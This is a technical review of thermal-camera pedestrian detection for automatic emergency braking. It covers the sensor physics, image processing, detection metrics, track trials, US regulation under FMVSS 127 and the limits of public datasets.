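# Thermal infrared pedestrian detection in automated driving: robustness and safety assurance

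## How a thermal camera and a neural network detect a pedestrian

Thermal pedestrian detection finds people near a road from the heat they give off. A thermal camera forms an image from longwave infrared radiation (about 8 to 14 micrometres), and a neural network, the detector, draws a box around each pedestrian in that image. Some expensive cars already show such images to the driver on a night-vision display. Suppliers now want to use them to help trigger the brakes, because the ordinary camera and radar behind today's emergency braking perform worst in the conditions where most pedestrian deaths occur. In *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking*, Jobert, Delubac and colleagues (2024) put about 70% of pedestrian deaths in the United States and Europe at night, in poor weather or on badly lit rural roads. They work for Lynred and Saint-Gobain,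 which make infrared sensors and vehicle glass, so they have a commercial interest in thermal detection.

How far a vehicle can depend on a thermal camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians depends on a chain of steps, several of which have no close counterpart in an ordinary camera. This section follows one frame through those steps, from the road to the brakes.

### Radiation, sensor and lens

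The word "infrared" covers two different kinds of car camera. A near-infrared camera works just beyond the red end of visible light and often needs a lamp, because it records reflected radiation as an ordinary camera does. According to *Infrared and Thermal Cameras* (2026), it can be used for night imaging or for monitoring the driver's eyes and head. A thermal camera needs no lamp, since people, roads and walls at everyday temperatures all emit longwave infrared. The difference matters most at a distance because, as Jobert and colleagues point out, light that travels from a headlamp to a pedestrian and back weakens with the fourth power of the distance. At twice the range, only a sixteenth as much light returns.

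How much a surface emits depends on its temperature and on its emissivity, the ratio of its emission to that of a perfect emitter (a blackbody) at the same temperature. An opaque surface reflects whatever share it does not emit. The camera therefore receives

L = ε·B(T) + (1 − ε)·L_s

where ε is the emissivity, B(T) is the blackbody radiation that Planck's law gives for temperature T, and L_s is the radiation arriving from the surroundings. Charlton, Stanley and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of constitutive pigmentation on the measured emissivity of human skin*, cite an accepted value of 0.98 for skin, and *Noncontact Body Temperature Measurement* gives about the same figure regardless of skin colour. Skin thus reflects almost nothing. Bare metal emits poorly and mirrors the sky or a nearby engine, which is why a thermal image shows apparent temperature.

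At everyday temperatures, a surface emits roughly 1.5% more radiation in this band for each extra degree, according to Planck's law. A face at 32 °C therefore emits about 15% more than a wall behind it at 22 °C. In winter, a coat covers most of a pedestrian, and because its outer surface is close to the air temperature, it may differ from the wall by far less.

The sensor behind the lens is a microbolometer, a grid of tiny heat-sensitive elements, one per pixel. Each element warms slightly under the incoming radiation, which changes its electrical resistance, and the electronics convert that change into a 14- or 16-bit number. Sensitivity is usually measured by the noise-equivalent temperature difference (NETD), the temperature difference in the scene that produces a signal equal to the sensor's own noise. Teledyne FLIR's *High Performance, Automotive-Qualified Thermal Camera* (2026) lists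 an NETD of 40 millikelvin, or 0.04 °C, for Tura, a current automotive camera. That figure applies after noise filtering, with an f/1 lens and at 60 frames a second. At that sensitivity, a pedestrian 2 °C warmer than the background would produce a signal 50 times the noise, and one only 0.1 °C warmer would produce a signal 2.5 times the noise. The datasheet value does not account for fog between the camera and the pedestrian, or for a pedestrian who covers only a few pixels.

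Ordinary glass is opaque at these wavelengths, so makers of thermal lenses use germanium, zinc selenide or chalcogenide glass. A thermal camera behind a normal windscreen would record little except the windscreen's own heat. Manufacturers therefore generally mount the camera on the bumper, where parked cars block its view and dirt collects. Jobert and colleagues instead drilled through a windscreen and fitted a one-inch infrared window next to the ordinary camera. The window passes more than 70% of the radiation in the band.

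Detection range depends largely on how many pixels a person covers. A person of height h at distance d covers h·f/(d·p) rows of the image, where f is the focal length of the lens and p is the pixel spacing. With a 14 mm lens and 12-micrometre pixels, someone 1.7 m tall covers about 43 rows at 46 m and 14 rows at 140 m. In field trials with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Jobert and colleagues found that their detector's average confidence fell to 80% at about 140 m with this camera. With a camera that had a quarter as many pixels and a shorter focal length, it fell to 80% at about 90 m. Performance did not differ significantly between day, dusk and night. These results are encouraging, but an average confidence of 80% does not mean that the detector finds 80% of pedestrians. At that distance, confidence in many single frames is presumably below the average, and the trials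 used only a few targets (a woman, a man, a cyclist and a man with a dog).

### From raw signal to image

Microbolometer pixels differ slightly in how they respond, and their responses drift as the camera warms up because the sensor has no cooling to keep its temperature steady. If uncorrected, this drift adds a fixed pattern of speckle and stripes to the image. Non-uniformity correction removes the pattern by giving each pixel its own gain a and offset b, so that a raw value x becomes a·x + b. *RASC* (2026) describes how the manufacturer can calculate both numbers at the factory by pointing the sensor at external references. These references are not available on the road, so the camera has to update the correction by other means.

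One way to correct errors between pixels is to periodically close a shutter in front of the sensor. The shutter has nearly the same temperature all over, so any difference between pixels at that moment is error, and the camera subtracts it from later frames. Each correction leaves a short gap in the video. *Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight* (2026) reports that these gaps were disruptive when steering fast aircraft by thermal images, and describes a scheduler that can delay a correction for up to two minutes while the aircraft is moving quickly. A car has the same trade-off between briefly losing the image and letting it slowly get worse.

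Shutterless correction avoids the gap. The software averages many frames, which works because the scene at each pixel changes as the car moves while the sensor's own error stays the same. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual choice in modern automotive cameras, with the correction repeating every few minutes. Tura combines a factory calibration of each pixel with shutterless noise removal. But according to *RASC*, correction from the scene settles slowly when little in view moves, and it works less well when something stationary lines up with the fixed pattern.

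The corrected image still has too many levels for most detectors. Its 14-bit pixels can take 16,384 values, and a step called equalization compresses these into the 256 of an ordinary image. The simplest method is linear scaling, which maps the coldest pixel to 0, the hottest to 255, and the rest proportionally in between. In a frame that runs from a −20 °C sky to a 60 °C exhaust, each grey level then spans about 0.3 °C, nearly eight times the sensor's NETD, so a pedestrian half a degree warmer than the background differs from it by one or two levels.

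Histogram equalization instead assigns grey levels to each temperature range in proportion to the number of pixels in it. If road and walls fill 80% of the frame, the sky 18% and a pedestrian 2%, the road and walls get about 205 of the 256 levels, many of which show texture and noise in the asphalt, and the pedestrian gets 5. Plateau equalization caps how much any one temperature range can count (the plateau limit). With a cap of 20% in this simplified case, the road and walls count as 20 instead of 80, so the pedestrian's share becomes 2 out of 40, or about 13 levels. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that major automotive suppliers use this method because it improves contrast with little computation and without amplifying noise.

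Most cameras recompute the mapping from frame to frame, as *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) found across nearly all the thermal datasets it covers. A pedestrian's brightness in the final image therefore depends on what else is in view, and a very hot object elsewhere can change it even if the pedestrian has not changed. *A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022) notes that most enhancement methods used for this compression are irreversible and lose information when they reduce the number of bits.

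### From image to braking request

Developers usually train the detector first on a large collection of labelled colour photographs, commonly COCO, from which it learns outlines, limbs and postures. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on thermal images with hand-drawn boxes. They start with colour photographs because labelled thermal images are scarce. Jobert and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their detector on only 5,700 pairs of thermal and colour images. Mainly the knowledge of shape carries over from colour to thermal images. Kim and An (2025), in *Contrast-Guided Cross-Modal Distillation for Thermal Object Detection*, trace duplicate boxes, missed small objects and confusion between classes to the low contrast and faint edges of thermal images.

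For each frame, the network outputs many candidate boxes, each with a class (person, bicycle, car) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Some designs, such as the YOLO family, do this in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first selects regions likely to contain an object and then classifies them. The detector then removes boxes that largely overlap a higher-scoring box, and discards those that score below a confidence threshold. Bhupathiraju and colleagues kept the default thresholds of 0.25 for two YOLO detectors and 0.7 for Faster R-CNN, whereas Jobert and colleagues used 0.8. These thresholds are not comparable across detectors, because a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of a pedestrian unless the scores have been calibrated.

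A box in a single frame is weak evidence for an emergency stop, so a tracker links boxes across successive frames, discards those that appear only intermittently, and estimates where the person is heading. If the tracker waits for five frames at 30 frames per second, a car at 60 km/h travels 2.8 m in that time. The vehicle also needs the person's distance and closing speed, which radar measures directly but a single thermal image gives only roughly. The braking software uses this information to calculate whether the paths of the car and the person will cross and how much time is left. It requests braking if they will cross and too little time is left.

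The car's stopping distance determines the minimum range at which the camera must detect a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, a car travels nearly 17 m during a one-second reaction time and another 28 m while braking at half the acceleration of gravity. Jobert and colleagues therefore ask for a detection range of more than 46 m, which leaves almost no margin if a pedestrian appears late from behind a van.

### Keeping score

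Suppose a test contains ten pedestrians and the detector returns ten boxes. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a pedestrian's hand-drawn box by at least 50%, where overlap means the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Now rank the detector's boxes by confidence. Say the top six are correct, number seven is a false obstacle (a detection where nobody stands), eight is correct, nine is false and ten is correct. Two pedestrians have no box at all. What the vehicle gets from this detector depends on where the threshold falls:

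| Boxes accepted, most confident first | Pedestrians found | False obstacles | Precision (correct share of boxes) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 40% |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.88 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 20% |

Average precision (AP) combines a detector's results at all thresholds into one number. In its simplest form, it takes the precision at the point where each pedestrian is first detected as the threshold is lowered, counts zero for those never detected, and averages over all ten: (6 × 1 + 0.875 + 0.8 + 0 + 0) / 10, or about 0.77. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over classes, and most papers quote it at 50% overlap. If the same detector had an AP of 0.93 on cars, its mAP over the two classes would be 0.85, which overstates its performance on pedestrians.

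In *Thermal Chameleon*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on FLIR ADAS, a public set of thermal road images, and changed only the conversion to 8 bits. The YOLOX detector reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.63 on nearly raw images, 0.65 with histogram equalization and 0.81 with the camera's own gain control. Sparse R-CNN reached 0.25, 0.63 and 0.61 respectively. Histogram equalization was therefore much worse than the camera's gain control for YOLOX, but slightly better for Sparse R-CNN. A test result applies only to a detector combined with a particular conversion, so the detector should be tested again if a camera update changes that conversion.

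AP has three weaknesses as a measure for braking. It does not fix a confidence threshold, so a detector with a respectable AP can still run at a setting that misses 40% of people. It also heavily penalizes small position errors on small boxes. If a distant pedestrian is 15 pixels tall and 5 wide, a box placed two pixels too far to one side overlaps by only 43% and counts as both a miss and a false obstacle, although a car would brake for it just the same. Finally, AP combines easy and hard cases in one score. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) separately reports the share of low-contrast targets found, and more studies could usefully do the same.

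The miss rate per frame is not enough to calculate the chance of missing a pedestrian throughout an encounter, because misses in consecutive frames are not independent. Whatever hid the pedestrian in one frame, such as a warm wall or a blurred outline, is usually still there a thirtieth of a second later. With a miss rate of 20% per frame, the chance of missing someone five times in a row is therefore higher than the roughly 1 in 3,000 expected if misses were independent.

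### Who is driving

Teledyne FLIR offers the same camera for driver night vision, driver assistance and self-driving vehicles, according to its product page, *Tura*. These uses place very different demands on the detector. When the system only displays an image or gives a warning, the driver watches the road and decides what to do, so a missed pedestrian means less help for the driver and a false detection is an annoyance. In pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB), the vehicle brakes by itself in the last seconds before a possible collision, though the driver must still watch the road. A false detection can then cause hard braking with a lorry behind, so designers have reason to set a high detection threshold, which causes the system to miss more pedestrians.

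A driverless vehicle has no driver to compensate for those misses. It has to detect pedestrians continuously, throughout its operational design domain (ODD, the conditions its operator has declared it fit for), and early enough to slow down gently. Evidence that is sufficient for a warning light is therefore weak for a robotaxi. *Infrared and Thermal Cameras* similarly notes that, for PAEB, a good thermal image does not prove that the vehicle will classify the person, predict the path and stop.

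### Four ways to fail

A missing or false box can have four quite different causes, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The system can miss a pedestrian when the person and the background emit nearly the same radiation, even if the camera works and the network has been trained to recognise pedestrians. At the extreme, called thermal crossover, the contrast vanishes. Jobert and colleagues ran one comparison on a hot summer day and remarked that such heat is unfavourable and not the most relevant case for emergency braking. That is fair for a system aimed at cold, dark roads, but a driverless car that operates in summer must also detect pedestrians in the heat. Retraining cannot restore a signal that the sensor never received, so the answer has to be another kind of sensor or a narrower ODD.

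A camera fault occurs when a part stops working as its maker specified. Examples include a dead row of pixels, a jammed shutter and a corrupted correction table. Engineers have long experience with such faults, and the camera can detect many of them itself. Ice or mud on the window is a borderline case, because it can make the image useless even when every component works.

Even with ample contrast and a working camera, a detector can fail in an unfamiliar scene if its training images included too little that resembled that scene. Lee and colleagues took detectors trained on American and European streets and tested them without retraining on a suburban route in Daejeon, South Korea. With histogram equalization, Sparse R-CNN's mAP fell from 0.63 on the American and European images to 0.20 in Daejeon. With linear scaling between the coldest and hottest pixel, its mAP was 0.63 on the American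 and European images and 0.64 in Daejeon. The drop was hard to foresee because the two methods had performed almost identically on the American and European images.

In deliberate interference, a person arranges heat or materials so that the detector misses someone or reports someone who is not there. Bhupathiraju and colleagues showed that an attacker can do this by exploiting the camera's normal correction and equalization, without access to the vehicle's software. An operator can estimate from driving records how often hot days and unusual scenes occur, but an attacker chooses when to act and can adapt to the defence. A million kilometres without an incident therefore offer little reassurance about attacks.

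To tell these causes apart after a crash, investigators need the raw 14- or 16-bit frames and the correction data the camera was using at the time. An 8-bit recording alone often does not show whether the pedestrian's contrast was missing at the sensor or was lost in the conversion to 8 bits.

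## Test-track trials of emergency braking with thermal cameras

Track trials test the whole sequence from detection to braking by driving a car towards a dummy pedestrian and checking whether the car stops by itself before hitting it. They provide the most direct evidence that a thermal camera can help a car brake for someone in the dark. That evidence is limited, and most of it comes from trials involving companies that sell thermal sensors or cameras.

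*Examination of Pedestrian Detection Systems* (Linder, 2020) reports that AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested production cars in 2019 and found that their emergency braking did not perform well at night. This weakness is the first reason for adding a thermal camera.

### The 2020 trial

In July 2020 FLIR Systems, now Teledyne FLIR, hired the testing firm VSI Labs to compare a car that had a thermal camera with four that did not use one for braking. VSI's own Ford Fusion combined a thermal camera, a radar, an ordinary camera and a neural network. The others were 2019 production cars: a Tesla Model 3, a Subaru Forester, a BMW X7 and a Toyota Corolla. BMW offered an optional thermal night-vision display on the X7, but it was not linked to the brakes.

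At the American Center for Mobility in Michigan, each car drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a soft dummy that VSI had heated to resemble a person. VSI adapted its five scenarios from Euro NCAP, Europe's new-car safety rating programme, and chose conditions likely to trouble standard systems. Two scenarios were in daylight, one with an adult dummy in white against a light background and the other with an adult dummy in dark, oversized clothing. In the two night scenarios, a child or a darkly dressed adult emerged from behind a parked car. In the fifth, the car left a dark tunnel and faced the glare of the rising sun as an adult crossed.

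VSI ran each scenario up to five times per car but stopped once the car had hit the dummy twice, to limit damage. The Ford completed all 25 runs, and VSI counted every one as a success. The four production cars did well by day but badly in the three night and glare scenarios, where VSI stopped eleven of the twelve car-scenario combinations after two hits.

Linder reports that the production cars passed 42 of 50 daytime runs, but four cars in two scenarios can make at most 40 runs. The total of 50 may include the Ford's ten daytime runs, which would leave the production cars with 32 passes out of 40.

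The production cars' glare results are also hard to compare with one another because the sun climbed during the testing. VSI tested the Ford first, at 7:15 a.m., with the sun about 12° above the horizon. By the time it started on the BMW, at 10:05, the sun was at about 40° and little glare remained. This order put the Ford at a disadvantage, so it cannot explain the Ford's success.

The Ford's perfect score also depends on the definition of success, because in two of its 25 runs the car touched the dummy without knocking it down. Both runs would have failed under the American standard that followed four years later.

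### The American night test

In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which covers new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The standard requires pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB) to operate at any forward speed between 10 and 73 km/h, and vehicles must also pass a series of track tests.

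The night tests are darker than most lit streets. Jobert and colleagues put the light level below 0.2 lux, roughly that of a full moon, and cite a case in which a car travelling at 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian. According to Driving Vision News, the track has no street lighting, the car runs on both low and high beam, and some of the dummies cross the road.

To pass, the car must not touch the dummy. Carmakers asked for contact to be allowed at up to 10 km/h, but NHTSA (2024) refused when it amended the standard that November. It estimated that a pedestrian struck at 5 mph (8 km/h) or less has a 75% chance of a minor injury, a 4% chance of a moderate one and a 1% chance of a worse one. It calculated that allowing such contact would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate injuries, 3 more serious injuries and 1 more death nationwide each year. VSI's description of all 25 Ford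 runs as preventing injury therefore seems too favorable.

Carmakers also wanted repeat runs, such as a test that a system passes by avoiding contact in five runs out of seven, but NHTSA also refused this. A poor system that hits the dummy in one run out of five would pass a single run 80% of the time and the five-out-of-seven test 85% of the time, so neither test would reliably identify it. The no-contact rule makes more difference to a good system. One that hits the dummy in 1% of runs would almost always pass the five-out-of-seven test, but it would have a 63% chance of at least one contact in 100 runs, and the standard doesn't limit how many runs NHTSA may make.

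Carmakers also argued that a system tuned never to touch the dummy will brake more often when nothing is there. Their trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, submitted a simulation of a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction, in which the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds, faster than a human driver following behind could react. NHTSA called the objection speculative because nobody had produced data showing that false braking would increase, but conceded that it had too little data to estimate how often false braking occurs. The standard includes two false-activation tests, which NHTSA does not consider comprehensive.

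### The 2024 trial and the cause of the gap

VSI returned to the Michigan track with Teledyne FLIR on 10 and 11 September 2024, this time using the scenarios of FMVSS 127. A Ford Fusion Hybrid research car carried Teledyne FLIR's latest automotive thermal camera, a radar and an ordinary camera. VSI compared it with three 2024 production cars that had radar, ordinary cameras or both. All four cars passed every daytime test. Electronic Design's *Thermal Imaging Helps Automakers Meet 2029 Nighttime AEB Safety Standards* (2024) reports that the Ford also passed every night test, while each production car failed at least two night scenarios. The article does not name the production cars or give the number of runs.

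A car that stops for a dummy in daylight has adequate brakes and workable braking software, so its failures at night probably came from recognising the dummy too late or not at all. The Ford performed as well in the dark as in daylight, which is consistent with it relying largely on a camera that needs no light to detect the dummy.

But the cars differed in more than the thermal camera. The Ford was a research vehicle with its own radar, neural network and braking thresholds. Carmakers have to set thresholds that customers will tolerate every day, while a prototype on a closed track can brake on very weak evidence of a pedestrian. A car that braked for every warm object would have scored as well as the Ford in the five scenarios, and VSI's tests for false braking were still preliminary when Linder wrote in 2020.

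A fairer comparison would use the same car with and without its thermal camera. The engineers would train the network separately for each configuration, adjust both to the same rate of false braking, and alternate the runs so that light and temperature affected both equally. Linder reports no such runs. The two VSI trials show that a car with a thermal camera can stop in conditions where several production cars failed to, but not how much of the improvement came from the camera.

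Teledyne FLIR's summary of the 2024 trial, *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report*, calls thermal cameras essential for effective pedestrian detection at night. NHTSA's tests suggest otherwise. In 2023 one production car avoided contact in all of NHTSA's pedestrian tests, although its maker had not designed it to meet the standard. Because the car sold for less than the average new car, NHTSA inferred that carmakers could comply without expensive new technology. The result shows that compliance is possible, but one car is not enough to show that it would be easy for the rest of the fleet.

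### A deadline in doubt

By late 2026 NHTSA had become less confident about the rest of the fleet. Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the compliance date for major carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small-volume manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The change is still a proposal, although the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes it sound final. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal is published in the Federal Register, and the 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

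The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) has also challenged the standard in court, petitioning the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025 to review it. The Alliance maintains that carmakers cannot practicably meet the standard with available technology. In February 2025, the government asked the court to suspend the case, and the court agreed. The case was still on hold in April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). It remained unresolved when NHTSA announced its proposal (Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report). The U.S. Department of Transportation separately postponed the effective date of the November 2024 amendments.

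Safety campaigners oppose the extension. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called it an unnecessary delay that endangers road users. NHTSA proposed the extension because of poor performance in low light, the problem thermal cameras address, but a later deadline would give carmakers less reason to buy the cameras soon.

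### Why the dummy needs heating

A carmaker that fits a thermal camera may get little credit for it in the official US test. The standard adopts ISO 19206-2:2018, an international specification for pedestrian dummies, according to NIST, the US standards institute. NHTSA's final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, covers how the dummy looks, how it reflects radar and how its limbs move, but has no heading for its thermal properties.

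After an hour outdoors in the dark, an unheated dummy is close to air temperature. If the background is at 10 °C, a face at 32 °C emits roughly 40% more longwave infrared than the background, while the dummy emits almost the same amount. An ordinary camera can pick up the dummy's clothes and outline in the headlamps, but a thermal camera may detect almost nothing. If the car's software brakes only when both cameras detect a pedestrian, the car could hit the dummy even though it would have stopped for a person.

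In daylight, a dummy may instead stand out more than a real pedestrian would. Sunshine can heat dark fabric over foam well above the temperature of the road, and a dummy cannot cool itself by sweating or moving blood to its skin.

Heating the dummy solves the first problem but can make the test too easy. A uniformly warm dummy is a much clearer target than a person in a thick winter coat, whose only visible warm areas may be the face and hands, or just the hands from behind. Teledyne FLIR considers commercially available heated dummies realistic and recommends them for tests with thermal cameras, though this recommendation also serves its interests. Linder says only that VSI heated its dummy to mimic a human. To judge whether a test was realistic, an engineer would need the surface temperatures of the dummy's head, torso and legs, and of the background behind it, during each run.

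### Range and stopping distance

In *On the Assessment of Thermal Cameras and Their Safety Implications*, Donà, Mattas and colleagues measured how well thermal cameras paired with a detector identified pedestrians, then simulated the effect on safety. They did not test whether a car brakes. Four of the seven authors work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and three at the sensor maker Lynred. For comparison, they roughly estimated what a passenger car with ordinary cameras can detect. They concluded that thermal cameras could significantly improve safety on rural roads if the sensor's resolution is high enough.

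The ranges of 90 m and 140 m that Jobert and colleagues reported come from field trials by the same two organisations. The night runs took place at under 5 lux, a looser limit than the 0.2 lux of the American test. Extra light has little effect on a thermal camera, but it could make an ordinary one look better in a comparison.

Whether such ranges are sufficient depends on how far the car travels before it stops. At speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is

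d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, a car with a 0.5-second delay travels 8.3 m before it starts to slow. Braking at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, takes another 17.4 m, so the car needs about 26 m to stop. The table applies the same assumptions to the speed of the 2020 trial and to the highest speed at which PAEB must operate. The last column gives the image height of a 1.75 m tall person at the stopping distance, for a camera with 640 pixels across a 50° field of view.

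| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Person's height in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 5.6 m | 7.7 m | 13 m | 90 pixels |
| 60 km/h | 8.3 m | 17.4 m | 26 m | 47 pixels |
| 73 km/h | 10.1 m | 25.7 m | 36 m | 34 pixels |

At 60 m the same person subtends about 1.7°. Spreading 640 pixels evenly over 50° gives 12.8 pixels per degree, so the person is about 21 pixels tall. The exact lens geometry gives 20, because pixels near the centre of a flat sensor each cover a slightly wider angle than those at the edges. Both heights meet Jobert and colleagues' rule of thumb that a typical network needs about 20 pixels to detect a pedestrian with high confidence. They consider the rule conservative because their detector reached its 80% threshold with people only 10 to 15 pixels tall.

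A car at 60 km/h that first detects the pedestrian at 60 m therefore has 34 m, or about two seconds, before it must begin its emergency stop. In that time the tracker can confirm the detection over about 60 frames. On a wet road where braking is limited to 4 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 43 m, close to the 46 m that Jobert and colleagues require, and the spare time falls to one second.

Long range matters less in the scenarios where the production cars did worst in 2020. At 40 km/h a car needs only 13 m to stop, which is well within the reach of dipped headlamps. The night dummies also emerged from behind a parked car, so no camera could have seen them at 60 m. If the thermal camera gave the Ford its advantage in these scenarios, it did so by making a nearby figure in dark clothing easier to recognise quickly.

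### How much a perfect score proves

Even a flawless trial leaves a wide range of possible failure rates if it is short. Suppose a car has the same chance p of hitting the dummy in every run, and one run does not affect another. The chance of n runs without a hit is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With five runs and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 45%. The Ford made five runs in each scenario in 2020, so its results in any one scenario are compatible with hitting nearly half of pedestrians. Pooling all 25 runs lowers the bound to 11%, but only for the average over that mix of scenarios. If the two runs in which the Ford touched the dummy count as failures, the pooled bound rises to 23%.

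It takes about 300 test runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system fails in less than 1% of runs, and about 30,000 to show that it fails in less than one in 10,000. No test track can repeat every scenario that many times with real cars and dummies.

Failures are far more informative than successes in a short trial. A car that hit the dummy in only 1% of runs would have about a one in 1,000 chance of hitting it twice within five attempts. VSI saw two hits in eleven of the twelve night and glare combinations. The 2020 trial is therefore much stronger evidence that the production cars performed badly in those scenarios than that the Ford was reliable.

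The formula also assumes that the runs are a fair sample of the conditions in which the car will drive. Repeated runs on one track, with one dummy and in one night's weather, don't meet that assumption. A car could stop in all 300 runs on a cool night and still fail to detect a pedestrian on a summer evening when the road is as warm as the person crossing it.

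## Tests on recorded images in bad weather, low contrast and unfamiliar scenes

A track trial covers a few dozen runs in one night's weather. With recorded images, a researcher can test a detector on thousands of frames from different streets and seasons, and repeat the test after every change to the network. However, these tests do not show whether a car would brake, and their results depend on which scenes the recordings include. Most public recordings contain little bad weather and few hot days, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how well a detector works when thermal contrast is lowest.

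### What the public datasets contain

FLIR ADAS is the standard dataset for driving. According to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), version 1.3 has 10,228 thermal images from streets and highways in Santa Barbara, California, taken between November and May, so it has none from high summer. The second version, from 2022, has about 13,000 pairs of thermal and colour images. Its labels cover 16 kinds of object and mark about 50,000 people. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, judge that the weather in most of these images is not difficult for either the thermal or the colour camera. Many researchers use only the 5,142 pairs in which the two images line up, a subset that Kim and An call the de facto benchmark.

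The KAIST dataset, released in 2015 by the Korean institute of the same name, contains more than 95,000 pairs of visible and thermal images taken from a moving car. Its labels cover only people. Other groups redrew some of the original bounding boxes because they were so poor. The dataset does not include the season or the outside temperature.

LLVIP (2021) has about 15,500 visible-infrared image pairs, taken mostly at night by fixed surveillance cameras. Its pedestrians are at a fairly constant distance from the camera, so they appear larger and more uniform in size than those a car camera records.

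Arbez and colleagues describe the most recent of these sets, which contains 4,000 pairs from 12 drives around Grenoble, France. The drives covered places from snowy ski resorts to sunny towns, at air temperatures from 3.7 to 30 °C. The labels give the temperature, season and time of day for each image, and how much of each person's body is hidden. They do not include rain, humidity or road temperature, and the set has no images taken below freezing or during a heatwave. The sensor maker Lynred funded the work and employs two of the five authors.

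The way people label thermal images can hide pedestrians that a detector misses. In the Grenoble set, annotators worked on the thermal and colour images separately and drew a box only where they could see the object in that image. If a pedestrian has the same apparent temperature as the wall behind, the annotator draws no box, and missing that person does not lower the detector's score. A detector could score very well on a hot evening on which it missed many people. Because the annotators also labelled the colour images, a researcher could count the people who have a box in the daylight colour images but none in the thermal ones. That count would give a first estimate of how often contrast vanishes on real roads.

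### How heat, clothing and weather remove contrast

On a sunny afternoon, asphalt can reach 50 °C while a pedestrian's clothes stay near 35 °C, so the person appears dark against a bright road. Late at night the road may have cooled to 20 °C, and the person appears brighter than the road. At some time in the evening the two temperatures must match, which is called thermal crossover. If the road cools by 3 °C an hour and the detector needs a difference of at least 1 °C, the contrast is too weak for about 40 minutes. The face, shirt and trousers have different temperatures and lose contrast at different times, so for part of that period only the person's head may be visible to the detector.

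*WiSARD* (2023), a dataset of aerial images for search and rescue, includes a coastal scene with people on rocks, which hold the day's heat longer than grass or soil. A detector using the thermal image found none of them, while one using the ordinary image found a person with high confidence. Concrete and asphalt also hold heat well. The coastal scene is a single example, so it does not show how often such misses occur.

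Measurements from roads are scarce. *Illumination and Temperature-Aware Multispectral Networks for Edge-Computing-Enabled Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that a network that adjusts to scene temperature cut the miss rate by 5.6% on KAIST as a whole and by 8.1% on dark, warm images. This is consistent with warmth making detection harder, but "warm" here meant a high sum of pixel values in the thermal image, which also depends on what is in view and how the camera converts its signal to 8 bits.

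A hot afternoon road poses a different problem from crossover. A person 15 °C cooler than the asphalt gives a strong signal but appears darker than the road, and a detector trained on winter images may have had no such examples. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, measured how stable the order of brightness between object classes is. In M3FD, a dataset from the Chinese city of Dalian, the order between cars and people mostly stays the same on clear days, on overcast days and at dusk, while the order between other pairs of classes changes from scene to scene. Zhao and colleagues therefore give the stable orderings more weight in training. More summer images would also help with reversed contrast, though not with crossover.

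In still air, the temperature of a winter coat's outer surface is approximately

T_surface = T_air + (T_skin − T_air) · R_air / (R_air + R_clothes)

where R_clothes is the thermal resistance of the clothing and R_air that of the thin layer of air around it. Take skin at 33 °C, air at −5 °C and typical resistances of 0.08 m²K/W for a thin shirt, 0.39 for heavy winter clothing and 0.1 for the air layer. The shirt would be about 21 °C warmer than the air, and the coat only about 8 °C warmer. Wind strips away part of the air layer. If R_air falls to 0.04, the coat is just 3.5 °C above the air.

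That is still almost 90 times the 0.04 °C sensitivity of a current automotive camera, so heavy clothing seldom makes a person invisible to the camera. More often, it weakens the radiation from the person's upper body, as *Robust Pedestrian Detection with Uncertain Modality* (2026) shows for winter clothes in a new dataset. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* attributes lost targets to heavy clothing and to warm surfaces behind the person. Neither paper reports a miss rate by type of clothing.

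Rain probably reduces contrast further. Evaporation cools wet clothes, and water brings roads, walls and coats closer to one temperature. Puddles also reflect the cold sky or warm buildings, which adds false shapes to the image. It is an open question how much the miss rate rises when pedestrians' clothes are wet, but a fairly simple experiment could measure this by recording the same people, dry and wet, on the same road.

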